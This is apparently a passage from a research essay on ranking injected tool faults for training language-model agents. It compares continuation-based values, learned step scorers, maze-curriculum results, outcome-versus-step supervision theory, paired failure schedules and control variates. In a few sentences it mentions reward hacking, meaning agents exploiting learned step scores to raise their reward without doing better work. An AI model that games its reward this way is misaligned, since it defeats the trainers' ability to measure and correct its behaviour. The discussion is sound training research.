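Ranking by the drop would put C first, even though the agent can't learn a repair from it. The average regain can't rank the faults either, because the value after the fault already averages over the agent's possible responses, which makes the average regain zero for every fault. The useful quantity is the spread of the regain across rollouts. It is largest for B, where some responses work and others don't, so training can reinforce the ones that work. The square of this spread is q²r(1−r), which is the part of the variance in final success that comes from the repair. Ranking by spread therefore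 uses the informative part of final success and excludes the variance from hotels and receipts.

The spread also reflects how a repair affects the agent's later chance of finishing, which fixed checks miss. In the earlier case where the agent finishes 20% of the time after repairing A and 50% after repairing B, the standard deviations become 0.06 and 0.25. Learned values can also give partial credit. An agent that pays twice may still get a refund and complete the trip, so its response might deserve 0.15, but a pass-or-fail check could only score it 0 or 1.

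But a spread of zero could mean either that nobody can repair the fault or that this agent hasn't yet learned how. A stronger prover can distinguish the two. Suppose the prover repairs B 90% of the time and then finishes 40% of the time, but can't rescue a trip after the agent's response fails. The prover's expected success just after the fault is 0.36. The agent's response raises that to 0.40 half the time and lowers it to 0 the other half. The average change is −0.16, which is how much worse the agent responds than the prover would. If the agent never repaired B, the change would be −0.36, while for C it would stay at zero. Setlur and colleagues' objection to strong provers still applies if the prover can undo the agent's mistakes afterwards. Their objection to using the agent's own policy doesn't apply to the spread, because the scores only select faults and the reward remains final success.

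### The price of continuation labels

The main objection is that continuations are themselves rollouts. To measure the spread for one fault, the trainer could collect eight responses and run eight continuations from each. In the 40-step booking task, the 64 continuations from step 7 take 2,112 agent steps and the eight short runs before them take 56, for a total of 2,168, compared with 320 for eight full rollouts. All 360 candidate faults would take about 780,000 steps instead of 115,000.

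The labels would also be noisy. When the true chance of success is 0.4, a label from eight continuations has a standard error of 0.17, which is larger than the spread for fault A. A fault that the agent always repairs would show a spread of about 0.17 instead of zero. The trainer can estimate this noise and subtract it, but the correction is rough with eight responses per fault.

The method can be worthwhile only if the trainer gets labels for a sample of faults, trains a scorer on them, and applies it to many more faults. The scorer has to work on faults it hasn't seen, and the trainer has to update it as the policy changes.

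Some environments don't allow continuations at all. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent can't go back and try again after it has sent an email or deleted a file. In a simulated booking system, the engineer can save and restore the records, so this objection is strongest when the agent practises on live services or on simulations not built to be reset.

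Error-Localized Policy Optimization (ELPO), introduced by Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) in *Learning from the Irrecoverable*, needs fewer continuations because it searches for a single step. It keeps the first half of a failed rollout and runs several continuations from there. If any succeeds, the agent could still have recovered at that point, so the search moves to the later half; otherwise it moves to the earlier half. Repeating this finds the first irrecoverable step, after which no continuation succeeds. A 40-step rollout needs about six probes instead of 40. ELPO runs more continuations from points where the model became less certain after a tool's reply, and it searches only some of the failed rollouts. The value of each branching point is the average over its n branches, r(s) = (1/n) Σ r(c), where r(c) is the value of a branch and a finished run's value is its final reward.

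Liang and colleagues motivate this with an experiment on failed rollouts from which 16 new attempts had also failed. They edited one step in each and sampled again. Correcting the first irrecoverable step rescued far more rollouts than correcting a random error. They also report that, in training on mathematics, science questions and code, their method got better results than other agent-training methods with similar sampling budgets.

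For a fault curriculum, it matters where the search ends. If the booking agent could still recover after the timeout but not after it paid a second time, its response to the timeout was at fault and is worth training on. If no continuation succeeds once the timeout has arrived, the fault is currently beyond the agent. But a handful of failed continuations doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. A mistake at an early probe also sends the search into the wrong half, and later probes can't correct this. ELPO looks for the point where a rollout became unrecoverable, so it has nothing to find in a rollout that recovered well.

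### Scores without continuations

A scorer can also learn values from old data, which takes fewer resources. *Digi-Q* (2025) trains a scorer for phone-operating agents entirely on recorded runs, including runs by mediocre agents. It uses temporal-difference learning, which adjusts the estimate at each step towards the estimate at the next one, so no run has to restart from the middle. Because the scorer rates pairs of screen and action, the trainer can compare several possible actions on one screen without carrying any of them out. A trainer could compare responses to a payment timeout this way if the recorded runs contained enough timeouts and enough different responses to them. Logs from tools that nearly always worked would contain too few timeouts for this.

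Another source is a stronger model's opinion. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model*, had DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, carry out search tasks and then reread each complete run. It gave every tool call two marks of 0 or 1, and the label is their product:

score = necessity × quality

Necessity means that a tool call made real progress towards the answer, and quality means that it used the tool correctly with reasonable parameters. The scorer has 3 billion parameters and was trained on 10,000 labelled runs. When its scores were added to the reward for a correct final answer, average accuracy rose modestly but consistently, by 1.2 to 2.2 points across eight combinations of model, training algorithm and task. On search questions, the method also beat an earlier scorer whose labels depended on whether a call could still lead to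 a correct answer, so scoring calls without continuations need not make the scores worse.

Rewarding quality alone led to too many tool calls, and rewarding necessity alone led to fewer but worse calls. Necessity is the riskier mark for recovery steps. If the booking agent checks the payment status after a timeout and finds that the payment went through, a judge who has read the whole run may mark the check as unnecessary, even though it was the right response. The experiments included no injected faults, so nobody has tested this.

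The cheapest method needs neither labels nor a separate scorer. Reinforcement learning usually penalises a model for moving away from its starting version, the reference policy. Under this penalty, the best possible policy π* multiplies the reference probability of each action by a factor that grows with the action's advantage:

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) × exp(A(s, a)/β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. Oh and colleagues rearrange this and call the result the Progress Advantage:

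A(s, a) = β log [π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)]

The formula provably still holds when tools give unpredictable replies. Suppose training has raised the probability that the agent checks the payment status after a timeout from 0.1 to 0.3, and lowered the probability that it immediately pays again from 0.4 to 0.2. The check then scores 1.10β and the second payment −0.69β. In practice, the trainer applies the formula to each word fragment and combines the results into a score for the step.

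Oh and colleagues tested this with published models, using it to pick the best of eight runs on each task. Averaged over four agent benchmarks, success rose from 33.1% for a typical run to 38.8% with a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 54.7% to 62.1% with a 9-billion-parameter one. The best dedicated reward model in the comparison reached 33.6% and 54.9%. The gains came mostly from online shopping and airline customer service. On the function-calling benchmark, the method only matched a single run in which the model always chose its most likely next word, and on the fourth benchmark it did worse than such a run. The researchers chose the rule for combining scores separately for each use, but they report that one fixed rule still beat the alternatives.

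The same scores predicted whether a whole run would succeed. Across four models, their AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen successful run scores above a failed one, was 0.72 to 0.87 on 50 airline tasks and 0.66 to 0.72 on 114 retail tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as a judge, did better on the retail tasks for three of the four models. In a separate test, the lowest-scoring step of each failed run was taken as the decisive error. On one of two sets of runs, this worked nearly as well as a method trained to find that error.

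Three problems limit the method's use for ranking faults. The formula assumes that the trained policy is close to optimal, which Oh and colleagues concede is hard to check. If training never included a broken payment tool, the policy was never trained to respond to one, so the ratio there may reflect general habits more than good recovery. The method also works poorly when the two policies are nearly identical, as they are at the start of training, when guidance for the curriculum is most useful. Finally, it scores actions and not states, so it can compare responses to a fault but can't measure the drop that the fault caused.

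A trainer has an advantage over Oh and colleagues, who mostly had to guess which published model was the reference. In a controlled test on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, they trained the agent themselves and knew the true reference. Using that reference, the score picked a successful run for all 64 starting positions. Using a related model instead, it beat random selection by only 4.1 points. In a game where moves sometimes slipped, the score fell well short of the best possible choice with every reference, because luck decided part of the outcome.

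In *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents*, Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026) would give up step scores altogether, objecting that they are expensive to label and that agents can learn to exploit them. Their scorer reads the whole run, writes a critique of its flaws, and gives one overall mark. Adding the mark to the reward raised accuracy on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, from 34.0% to 36.9%. Accuracy rose to 43.7% when the agent could also use the critiques to revise its answers during training. A critique might identify a badly handled payment, but an overall mark again includes the noise from the hotel and the receipts.

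### Critics that already choose tasks

Developers of web and phone agents have used learned scorers, often called critics, to choose practice tasks since at least 2024. WebRL, a training method for web agents described in *AutoGLM* (2024), rewrites the instructions of failed tasks into simpler or more complicated ones. A critic filters them, and those that pass become the tasks for the next phase of training. *DigiRL* (2024), a method for phone agents, automatically builds a curriculum using a value function that estimates success for each instruction. Neither method needs a new set of rollouts to judge each candidate task.

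Both critics score the task as a whole. A fault trainer could add the fault to the critic's input and compute V(1−V) from its prediction, which would estimate learnability without new rollouts. But like final success, this estimate would not separate trouble with the payment from trouble with the hotel. For that, the critic would also have to score the states just after the fault and just after the response. Other curricula rank environments by the size of the critic's prediction errors.

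### How accurate the scorers are

All of this depends on a scorer that judges agent steps correctly, and scorers trained on mathematics don't. Li and colleagues built *ToolPRMBench* from 984 decisions in four tool-use benchmarks. Each item contains the history, the available tools, a correct action and a plausible wrong one. The scorer must pick the correct action, so guessing gives 50%. Some wrong actions are single mistakes on an otherwise correct path, and others come from complete failed runs in which a language model located the first error.

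| Type of scorer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Four scorers trained for mathematics or the web | 49–53% |
| Open general models, 1.7 to 70 billion parameters | 43–63% |
| GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73–75% |
| Best 4-billion-parameter scorer trained on tool use | 78.6% |

The specialised scorer leads on average only because of the function-calling items, where it scored 86.4% and the three large commercial models scored 41–46%. GPT-5 was more accurate on each of the other three sets. The commercial models' function-calling scores are below the 50% expected from guessing, which is suspicious, especially because GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were also among the three models that checked the labels. Human reviewers agreed with 96 of 100 sampled labels, which makes widespread labelling errors unlikely but doesn't explain the low scores.

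A fault curriculum keeps producing situations that the scorer hasn't seen, so its accuracy on unfamiliar tools matters most. Li and colleagues found that on such tools, accuracy fell by 20.4% and 13.6% in relative terms for two scorers trained on labelled examples, but rose by 21.8% for one trained by reinforcement learning. When they used scorers to pick the best of eight runs, those with higher benchmark accuracy tended to improve the agent's results more, and those below 50% often made them worse.

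*AgentProcessBench* is closer to what a fault trainer needs because its labels explicitly cover recovery. People labelled 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs by five models on 200 tasks. A step gets +1 if it advances the task, which includes noticing and correcting an earlier error. It gets 0 if it is reasonable but achieves little, such as opening a valid web address that returns an error. A wrong or harmful step gets −1, as do later steps that depend on the mistake, until the agent corrects it. Two annotators agreed on 89.1% of steps.

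The best of 20 models, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with extended reasoning, matched the human label on 81.6% of steps and found the first error, or correctly reported none, in 65.8% of runs. The best open model reached 68.5% and 52.0%. Judging by the published proportions, a scorer that called every step correct would match about 63% of the labels, so the open model is only slightly better on that measure. The two models examined in detail also rated steps too highly, often labeling neutral ones as positive.

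One labelling rule conflicts with the fault designs described earlier. Repeating a failed action without a real change of strategy counts as harmful, but in *Bench2Robust*'s retry scenario a simple retry is the right response. A scorer trained on these labels could penalize correct retries.

Comparing faults A and B takes 9 rollouts of each with a perfect repair check and 61 by final success. If a scorer gives a yes-or-no verdict on the repair and errs equally often in both directions, the trainer needs 27 rollouts of each fault at 82% accuracy and 88 at 68.5%. Although 88 is more than final success requires, the runs can stop at step 7, so they still take only about a quarter as many agent steps as scoring by final success. Generous scorers, however, don't err equally in both directions. If they are most generous when nothing in the tool's reply looks wrong, they will overrate the agent's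 handling of silent faults, which fixed checks cover worst.

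## The case for counting only final success

More rollouts reduce the noise in an estimate, but they don't correct an estimate of the wrong quantity. In the earlier example, a repair check that passed 80% of unrepaired payments gave faults A and B the same measured repair rate, so no number of rollouts could distinguish them. Counting completed trips distinguishes them after about 61 rollouts of each, because an unrepaired payment fails the final check.

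Noise is also easier to detect than bias. A trainer can calculate the standard error of a success rate from the same rollouts, and run more if the error is too large. A trainer can't detect bias in a repair check from the check's output alone, and has to compare it with final success, which takes the full rollouts that the trainer wanted to avoid.

In the clearest precedent, researchers training agents to navigate mazes chose training levels by step-level scores for several years. A direct comparison with measured success then showed that they had been choosing the wrong levels.

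### Scores built on a critic's errors

In unsupervised environment design, a program generates practice levels, such as mazes, and chooses which ones the agent trains on. It usually looks for levels with high regret, which is the gap between the best possible return on a level and the agent's own return. The return is the total reward, with later rewards discounted. Nobody knows the best possible return on a newly generated maze, so researchers estimated regret from the agent's critic, which predicts the return V(o) the agent will get after observing o.

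Positive value loss starts from the critic's error at each step:

δ_t = R_t + γV(o_{t+1}) − V(o_t)

Here R_t is the reward at step t and γ is the discount factor. The error is positive when a step turns out better than the critic expected. The score adds up the errors from each step onwards, replaces negative sums with zero, and averages over the T steps of the episode:

PVL = (1/T) Σ_t max(Σ_{k≥t} (γλ)^{k−t} δ_k, 0)

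The constant λ sets how quickly the weight on later errors falls. Maximum Monte Carlo instead compares the critic's predictions with R_max, the highest return the agent has ever achieved on the level:

MaxMC = (1/T) Σ_t (R_max − V(o_t))

These scores work in a simple case. Suppose the reward for reaching the goal is 1, there is no discounting (γ = λ = 1), and the critic predicts the same value throughout the episode. If the agent succeeds half the time and the critic correctly predicts 0.5, positive value loss is 0.5 after a success and 0 after a failure, or 0.25 on average. For any success rate p, an accurate critic gives an average of p(1−p), which is the learnability. If the agent has solved the level at least once, maximum Monte Carlo gives 1−p, which is the regret.

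Suppose the agent always solves another level, but the critic observes only a small part of the maze and predicts 0.6. Both scores are 0.4, although the agent has nothing left to learn on this level. Positive value loss therefore ranks it above the level the agent solves half the time.

### What the scores selected

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested whether this happens in practice. They used JaxNav, a simulator in which a robot finds its way to a goal using laser range readings. Their agent had trained with Prioritised Level Replay (PLR), which generates random levels, keeps the highest-scoring ones in a buffer and trains on them. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly over ten bands of success rate from 0 to 1. They ran the agent on each level again, with ten parallel workers for 512 steps each, and compared the two scores with the measured success rates.

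Maximum Monte Carlo did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with the success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that many mastered levels scored as high as the useful ones.

The training buffers show the consequences. The comparison includes ACCEL, a method that also makes small edits to high-scoring levels to create new ones.

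| Source of levels | Mean learnability | Mean success rate | Median success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLR, positive value loss | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| PLR, maximum Monte Carlo | 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| ACCEL, positive value loss | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| ACCEL, maximum Monte Carlo | 0.01 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Random levels | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Levels chosen by measured p(1−p) | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

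The agent solved 69% of attempts on random levels, but the levels' mean learnability was only 0.01, so it must have nearly always solved or nearly always failed almost every level. Useful levels were rare, and the step-level scores identified them hardly more often than chance.

Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the critic's errors swamp the scores. The robot sees only its immediate surroundings, so the critic can't predict returns well. An additional experiment supports this. They ranked solvable levels by 1−p, measured from rollouts, which is close to true regret for those levels. An agent trained on the top-ranked levels did about as well as one trained on levels with high measured learnability, so regret was a sound target but had been badly estimated.

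This precedent applies most directly to the learned scorers of the previous section. Ranking faults by the spread of the regain, or by V(1−V), requires a critic that can value the states around a fault. A silent fault makes those states hard to value for the same reason as in the maze, because the critic's input may include a $310 receipt but not the actual fare of $240. A fixed check of the payment records involves no prediction, so the experiment is weaker evidence against it.

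### Running the agent and counting

Rutherford and colleagues propose a replacement called sampling for learnability. The trainer generates a batch of random levels, runs the current policy on all of them, calculates p(1−p) for each and keeps the levels with the highest values. The agent trains on these, sometimes mixed with random levels, until the trainer repeats the selection. In the robot experiments, the trainer made a new selection every 50 updates, testing 5,000 levels for 2,000 steps each and keeping 100.

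Methods were compared by each agent's success on its own worst levels. Each agent first played 10,000 random solvable levels, ten times each, to find the fraction of levels on which it did worst. It then played those levels again, because the low scores used to choose them partly reflected bad luck.

With a single robot, the methods performed similarly over all the levels, but sampling for learnability did better on the worst levels, over a wide range of cutoffs for which levels counted as worst. In Minigrid, a standard set of grid mazes, most methods performed similarly on hand-designed tests, and sampling for learnability was clearly better on the worst levels. With several robots at once, the earlier methods did not beat training on random levels, and sampling for learnability beat them all. It also performed best on XLand-Minigrid, a more varied set of tasks, when it had the same computing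 time as PLR.

These results are strong evidence that a simple count can beat a sophisticated estimate. But the count was unusually fast because the simulator runs thousands of levels in parallel on a graphics processor, and Rutherford and colleagues warn that others must account for the extra rollouts. With one robot, each selection took 10 million simulator steps, while the 50 updates between selections took about 6.6 million (256 parallel environments running for 512 steps per update). For a language-model agent, where generating rollouts can take most of the training time, the same proportions would make training take roughly two and a half times as long. The fair comparison would then be with an agent that trains on random faults for that longer time.

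Final success also identified mastered levels more reliably in the maze experiments than it does in fault training. A maze that the agent always solves gives eight successes in eight attempts, so its estimated learnability is exactly zero and the trainer never counts it as useful. The estimate can still miss a hard level that the agent rarely solves, but this matters little when there are thousands of other candidates. In fault training, failures later in the task can make a mastered fault look as useful as any other, as the booking example showed.

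Rutherford and colleagues also restrict their method to deterministic environments with pass-or-fail outcomes. If the practice tools fail at random, a trip with an unavoidable 50% chance of failure can have a learnability of 0.25, the maximum, although no policy could raise its success rate above 50%.

### Repairing the step-level score

The failure of two scores doesn't rule out a better one. Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, argue that positive value loss omits part of the regret. An agent can fall short because its critic values states badly or because it doesn't know what its actions will lead to. They therefore train a second model to predict the next observation and add its average error to the score:

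estimated regret = PVL + α × prediction error

They also estimate how much practice on one level helps with others. They call this co-learnability and measure it as the average fall in estimated regret across the levels replayed in the next training cycle. The trainer ranks levels by estimated regret plus β times co-learnability, where β is a fixed weight.

On 12 unseen Minigrid mazes, agents trained this way for 10,000 updates outperformed agents trained with earlier methods for 20,000. After the same number of updates, their mean success rate was 22% higher than ACCEL's in relative terms, and training took 6% more computing time. On a simulated two-legged walker, the mean score across six terrains was 50 with ACCEL and 90 with this method, with standard errors of about 11 and 13. The method also selected harder terrains. After 10,000 updates, 14.6% of the terrains in its buffer exceeded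 at least two of the researchers' difficulty thresholds, whereas ACCEL's buffer contained no such terrain even after 20,000.

Both additions raised success. In a test on the mazes with five training runs per version, the full method succeeded in 70% of attempts, compared with 60% without the prediction error and 50% without co-learnability. But when Cho and colleagues raised the weight on the prediction error from 1 to 100, success fell to 7%. Anyone who repairs a score by adding terms also has to find weights for them, and can judge those weights only by measured success.

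Cho and colleagues left sampling for learnability out of these experiments and compared it with their method on the multi-robot version of JaxNav instead. The maze and walker results therefore show that step-level scores can improve, but not whether they beat a direct count. The new terms would also need changes before they could be used to score faults. A tool that times out at random remains unpredictable however well the agent copes with it, so its prediction error stays high and the trainer would keep selecting it. Co-learnability is closer to informativeness because it measures whether training on one thing improves performance on others. But the formula gives the same value to every level trained in the same cycle, so a trainer who mixes many faults in each cycle would need many cycles to separate their effects.

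### What outcomes can reveal about steps

Step-level feedback seems to contain more information than final success, so an agent may need fewer rollouts to learn from it. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, step-level feedback reduces the number of rollouts needed by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps, meaning a fixed power of that number rather than an exponential.

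They start with recorded runs that carry only a total reward. They fit a function that assigns a reward to each state and action, choosing the one whose sums along the runs best match the recorded totals. A shopper could work out the prices of individual groceries in the same way from enough receipts that show only the total, provided that the baskets differ. Any learning method that needs step rewards can then use the fitted ones. For a policy π, the error in its estimated performance is at most of the order of

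H^{3/2} × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / N)

where H is the number of steps, N is the number of recorded runs, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the allowed chance that the bound fails. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, between how often π reaches that state and takes that action and how often the policy that produced the data did.

The guarantee has three main conditions:

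- C must be small, so the recorded runs must include the situations that the new policy will get into.
- The true reward function must be among the candidates.
- The total must be a sum of step rewards that depend only on the current state and action.

The coverage condition in Jia and colleagues' analysis is milder than the one in an older style of analysis, which uses the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for a whole run. That ratio can grow exponentially with the run's length. If the new policy is 1.2 times as likely as the old one to take each of the 40 actions in a run, the whole run is about 1,500 times as likely. Jia and colleagues need only the ratio for individual states and actions, which can stay small because many different runs pass through the same state.

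But this advantage may disappear for a language-model agent. If the state is the full conversation so far, the last state identifies the entire run, and the two ratios are equal. The condition is more plausible when the state is a compact record, such as which bookings exist and which payments have gone through.

The polynomial factor also matters in practice. With the same coverage, the number of runs the bound requires grows with H³, so a 40-step task would need 64 times as many as a 10-step task. The bound is an upper limit, and the real number could be much lower.

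The theorem also gives a trainer less support for using final success to choose faults than for using it to reward the agent. It concerns estimating how well a policy performs, and the fitted rewards can do that without identifying the important step. For example, a reward of 1 at the last step of every completed trip matches the totals perfectly but gives no information about the payment timeout.

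### Two results in the other direction

Guo (2026), in the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, compares two ways of learning a verifier, which judges whether a chain of n reasoning steps reaches the right answer. Guo claims that a learner given a label only for the final answer needs more examples than one given a label for every step, by a factor of order n/ln n. This factor is about 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100, and would be about 11 for the 40-step booking task.

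The gap requires what Guo calls chain non-redundancy, which means that there are two models that give the same final answers equally often but differ in their intermediate steps. The proof uses n such models, each with one unusually error-prone step in a different position and slightly better steps elsewhere. Their overall success rates are identical, so the learner has to search for the weak step. If there are no such differences in the intermediate steps, the two kinds of label are equally informative up to a constant.

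Guo points out that the thesis is compatible with the theorem of Jia and colleagues. Jia and colleagues estimate how well policies perform under a coverage condition, while Guo's learner has to recognise correct chains without such a condition. A factor of n/ln n also grows more slowly than n, so it fits within a polynomial limit.

The size of the gap is less certain. The thesis gives an error limit for each kind of label, but the limits differ only by a logarithmic factor, so the ratio of n/ln n doesn't follow from them alone. They are also too loose to predict how many examples a large model needs. A measurement on mathematics problems with about 14 steps provides better support. Answer labels required 4.8 times as many examples as step labels, while the theory predicts 5.4, or 4.1 after allowing for errors in the step labels.

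*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) gets a much larger gap from a different assumption. If each later step blurs the difference between a good and a bad earlier step, the final result's evidence about the earlier step shrinks exponentially with the number of steps in between. With a fixed number of runs, there is a maximum distance beyond which final results can't reliably show whether a step was good. In the paper's example, a factory tests 10,000 finished wafers. The limit is about 47 stages if 85% of the signal survives each stage, and 72 if 90% survives.

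The same calculation, with the same initial signal strength, gives a rough estimate for the booking task. The timeout comes 35 steps before the end, so tracing its effect would take about 200 rollouts at 90% survival and 1,500 at 85%. Emadi states that the theorem of Jia and colleagues does not apply to his setting, because coverage there worsens exponentially with the number of steps.

The right assumption depends on the fault. A missing payment stays in the records and fails the final check regardless of what the agent does next. Later mistakes can hide its effect by making the trip fail anyway, but they don't erase it. But if the agent remarks early on that the receipt looks wrong and never acts on it, the final result may contain almost no trace of whether it noticed. Final success is therefore a better guide to whether the agent repaired a fault than to whether it noticed one.

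### Why DeepSeek gave up step rewards

Some developers have chosen to score final results for practical reasons. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained largely with fixed rules that checked the final answer and its format. DeepSeek's technical report listed process reward models among the approaches that had not worked, and gave three reasons. First, steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, a learned scorer invites reward hacking, in which the model raises its score without doing better work, and retraining the scorer takes more computation and complicates the process. The report gave no figures for these attempts.

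The first reason is weak for agents that use tools, because each tool call is a natural step and the trainer knows where the fault occurred. The second still applies, since even the best model on AgentProcessBench misjudged nearly a fifth of the steps. But automatic labels can be useful. Ma and colleagues trained a successful scorer of tool calls on labels written by R1 itself.

Reward hacking is a serious concern when the scores are part of the agent's reward, but less of one when the trainer uses them only to choose faults. DeepSeek found process reward models useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but not useful enough to justify the extra computation during large-scale training. Choosing faults is closer to ranking, so DeepSeek's conclusion doesn't rule it out, though the trainer still has to keep the scorer accurate as the agent changes.

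### Giving every rollout the same luck

A trainer who scores only final success can still reduce the noise in that score. Some of the variation between rollouts comes from the agent's choices and some from the environment, such as when the hotel search happens to fail in one rollout but not in another. The trainer can remove much of the environmental variation from a comparison by exposing both rollouts to the same failures.

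In *Luck Is Not Skill*, Sakib (2026) studied such paired rollouts for group-relative training. Each group gets a new schedule, shared by all its rollouts, that sets in advance which tool calls will fail. The schedule assigns an outcome to each combination of tool, resource and attempt number rather than to each step number, because two rollouts soon make different calls. For instance, the second attempt to read a particular order fails in all eight rollouts or in none, regardless of the step at which the agent makes it.

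The total variance of final success is the sum of two parts:

p(1−p) = σ²_env + σ²_pol

σ²_env is the variance between schedules, and σ²_pol is the variance that remains when the schedule is fixed. The difference between two rollouts' rewards has variance 2(σ²_env + σ²_pol) if their schedules are independent and only 2σ²_pol if they share one. Sakib calls the fraction σ²_env / p(1−p) the luck share. In his experiments with tool faults, it averaged 0.33 to 0.38 before training and 0.44 to 0.53 afterwards, but he had set the faults to make luck matter.

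This also addresses the coin-flip problem in sampling for learnability. In an environment with random failures, σ²_pol is the average learnability once the schedule is fixed, so it is zero for a trip that depends only on an unavoidable coin flip. But measuring it takes several rollouts under each of several schedules. Sakib used eight schedules with eight rollouts each, or 64 rollouts per task.

Pairing makes the overall success rate p harder to estimate, because rollouts that share a schedule succeed or fail together more often. With a luck share of 0.35, eight paired rollouts give only about as much information about p as 2.3 independent ones. To compare faults, a trainer should therefore draw many schedules and run every candidate fault once under each.

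If shared luck affects faults A and B alike, pairing would reduce the 61 rollouts of each fault to about 41 if that luck accounts for a third of the variance, or to 31 if it accounts for half. This helps, but scoring the repair with an accurate check takes only 9 rollouts of each. Pairing can't remove the variation that comes from the agent's own choices about hotels and receipts.

The benefit for training is also conditional. Sakib proves that pairing leaves the average update unchanged when the trainer subtracts the group average without dividing by the standard deviation. But in an example he constructs, where the final check sometimes fails a correct rollout, pairing reduces the variance of the reward comparison by 9% and more than doubles the variance of the update. With a shared schedule, the error affects either the whole group or none of it, so the group produces either a full update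 or no update.

Sakib trained a 2-billion-parameter model on simulated office tasks, such as changing addresses and issuing refunds, in which each tool call had up to a 25% chance of failing. At eight stages of training, he measured how much the updates varied, using the version that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Pairing reduced the variance of the updates by 40% to 63% for tool faults and by 21% to 30% for errors in the final check.

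The effect on learning was less clear. With three training runs of each kind, the paired agents completed 66.8% of test tasks under faults and the others 61.8%. The three differences were 4.0, 1.0 and 10.2 points. Before most of the runs, Sakib had registered a stricter criterion, which required average success throughout training to improve in all three pairs. It fell very slightly in one pair, so the result missed the criterion. The result also missed it when the noise came from errors in the final check, where the average difference was close to zero.

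Pairing also produced more groups that gave the agent no training update. Under tool faults, 52% to 54% of paired groups had identical rewards, compared with about 13% of unpaired groups. If a shared schedule includes an outage that no response can overcome, all eight rollouts fail and produce no update. Some of the reward differences in unpaired groups were due only to luck, so losing them may do no harm, but Sakib did not measure how many were useful.

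Pairing is therefore most promising when the trainer controls the environment's randomness, luck explains much of the variation, and most schedules still leave the agent a chance to succeed. A simulated booking system can meet all three conditions, but live services don't meet the first because the trainer can't repeat the same outage.

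## The case for combining short runs with a few full ones

Recovery scores take little compute but can be biased, while final success is unbiased but requires many full rollouts. The middle view is that a trainer should use both. It would start many rollouts, stop most of them soon after the fault, and let a few continue to the end. Most of the data would come from the short runs, and the trainer would use the completed ones to correct any bias.

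### How a few full runs correct many short ones

The standard statistical tool for this is a control variate, a measurement that takes little compute and tends to rise and fall with one that takes much more. If the few high-compute measurements come from a lucky sample, the trainer can use the low-compute measurement to detect the luck and adjust for it.

Suppose the trainer starts 40 rollouts of the booking task with the payment timeout and pauses them all at step 7. By then the agent has repaired the payment in 22 of them, or 55%. The trainer picks ten of the 40 at random and lets them continue. The agent had repaired the payment in seven of these ten, and it completes the trip in four of those seven and in none of the other three. The raw success rate is 40%, but the payment was repaired in 70% of these ten runs, compared with 55% of all 40. A repair raises the chance of success by 4/7,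 or 0.57, so the corrected estimate is 0.40 − 0.57 × (0.70 − 0.55) = 0.31.

In this case the answer is just the repair rate times the chance of finishing after a repair, 0.55 × 4/7. The general formula also covers agents that sometimes succeed without a repair:

estimate = Ȳ_n − β(Z̄_n − Z̄_N)

Here Y is final success, Z is the score at the stopping point, N is the number of rollouts started, and n is the number completed. A bar marks an average over that many rollouts. The slope β is how much expected success rises when the score rises by one. With the best slope, the variance of the estimate is about

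s²[(1−ρ²)/n + ρ²/N]

where s² is the variance of final success, p(1−p), and ρ is its correlation with the score. If ρ is 0, the short runs contribute nothing and the variance is s²/n. If ρ is 1, the estimate is as good as if all N rollouts had finished.

A biased check doesn't bias this estimate. If the check passes too many payments, it does so in both Z̄_n and Z̄_N, and the subtraction cancels the error. A bad check only lowers the correlation, which makes the short runs less useful. But the trainer has to choose the completed runs at random, and estimating β from only a few of them adds a small error.

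### When short runs are worth their cost

A direct calculation, not a published result, gives the break-even point. Let a full run cost 1 and a short run cost a fraction c of that. Starting N runs and completing n of them costs cN + (1−c)n. For a fixed budget, the variance is lowest when

N/n = √(ρ²(1−c) / ((1−ρ²)c))

This ratio is above 1 only if ρ²(1−c) is greater than (1−ρ²)c, which simplifies to ρ² > c. If the squared correlation is below the relative cost of a short run, the trainer should finish every run. Above that point, the cost of reaching a given precision, as a share of the cost with full runs only, is

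(√((1−ρ²)(1−c)) + √(ρ²c))²

| Correlation with final success | Runs started per completed run, c = 0.2 | Saving, c = 0.2 | Saving, c = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.4% | 9% |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 9% | 27% |
| 0.9 | 4.1 | 37% | 61% |

Even if short runs were free, the saving could not exceed ρ².

By this rule, short runs add little in the booking example. A run that stops at step 7 of 40 uses 0.175 as many steps as a full one. The squared correlation between repair and final success, which is the share of the variance in final success that comes from the repair, is 6% for fault A and 25% for fault B. Short runs therefore don't help with A, and they save less than 1% of the steps with B. If the agent finished the trip 90% of the time after a repair, the savings would be 10% for A and 41% for B, but then 13 full rollouts of each fault would be enough to tell the two apart.

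Noise from the hotel and the receipts makes the repair a poor predictor of final success. The correction also gives the trainer only an unbiased estimate of p, and A still scores higher than B on learnability based on p, although the agent has more to learn from B. How closely noticing and repair correlate with success in real agents has to be measured.

### Proxy scores in other searches

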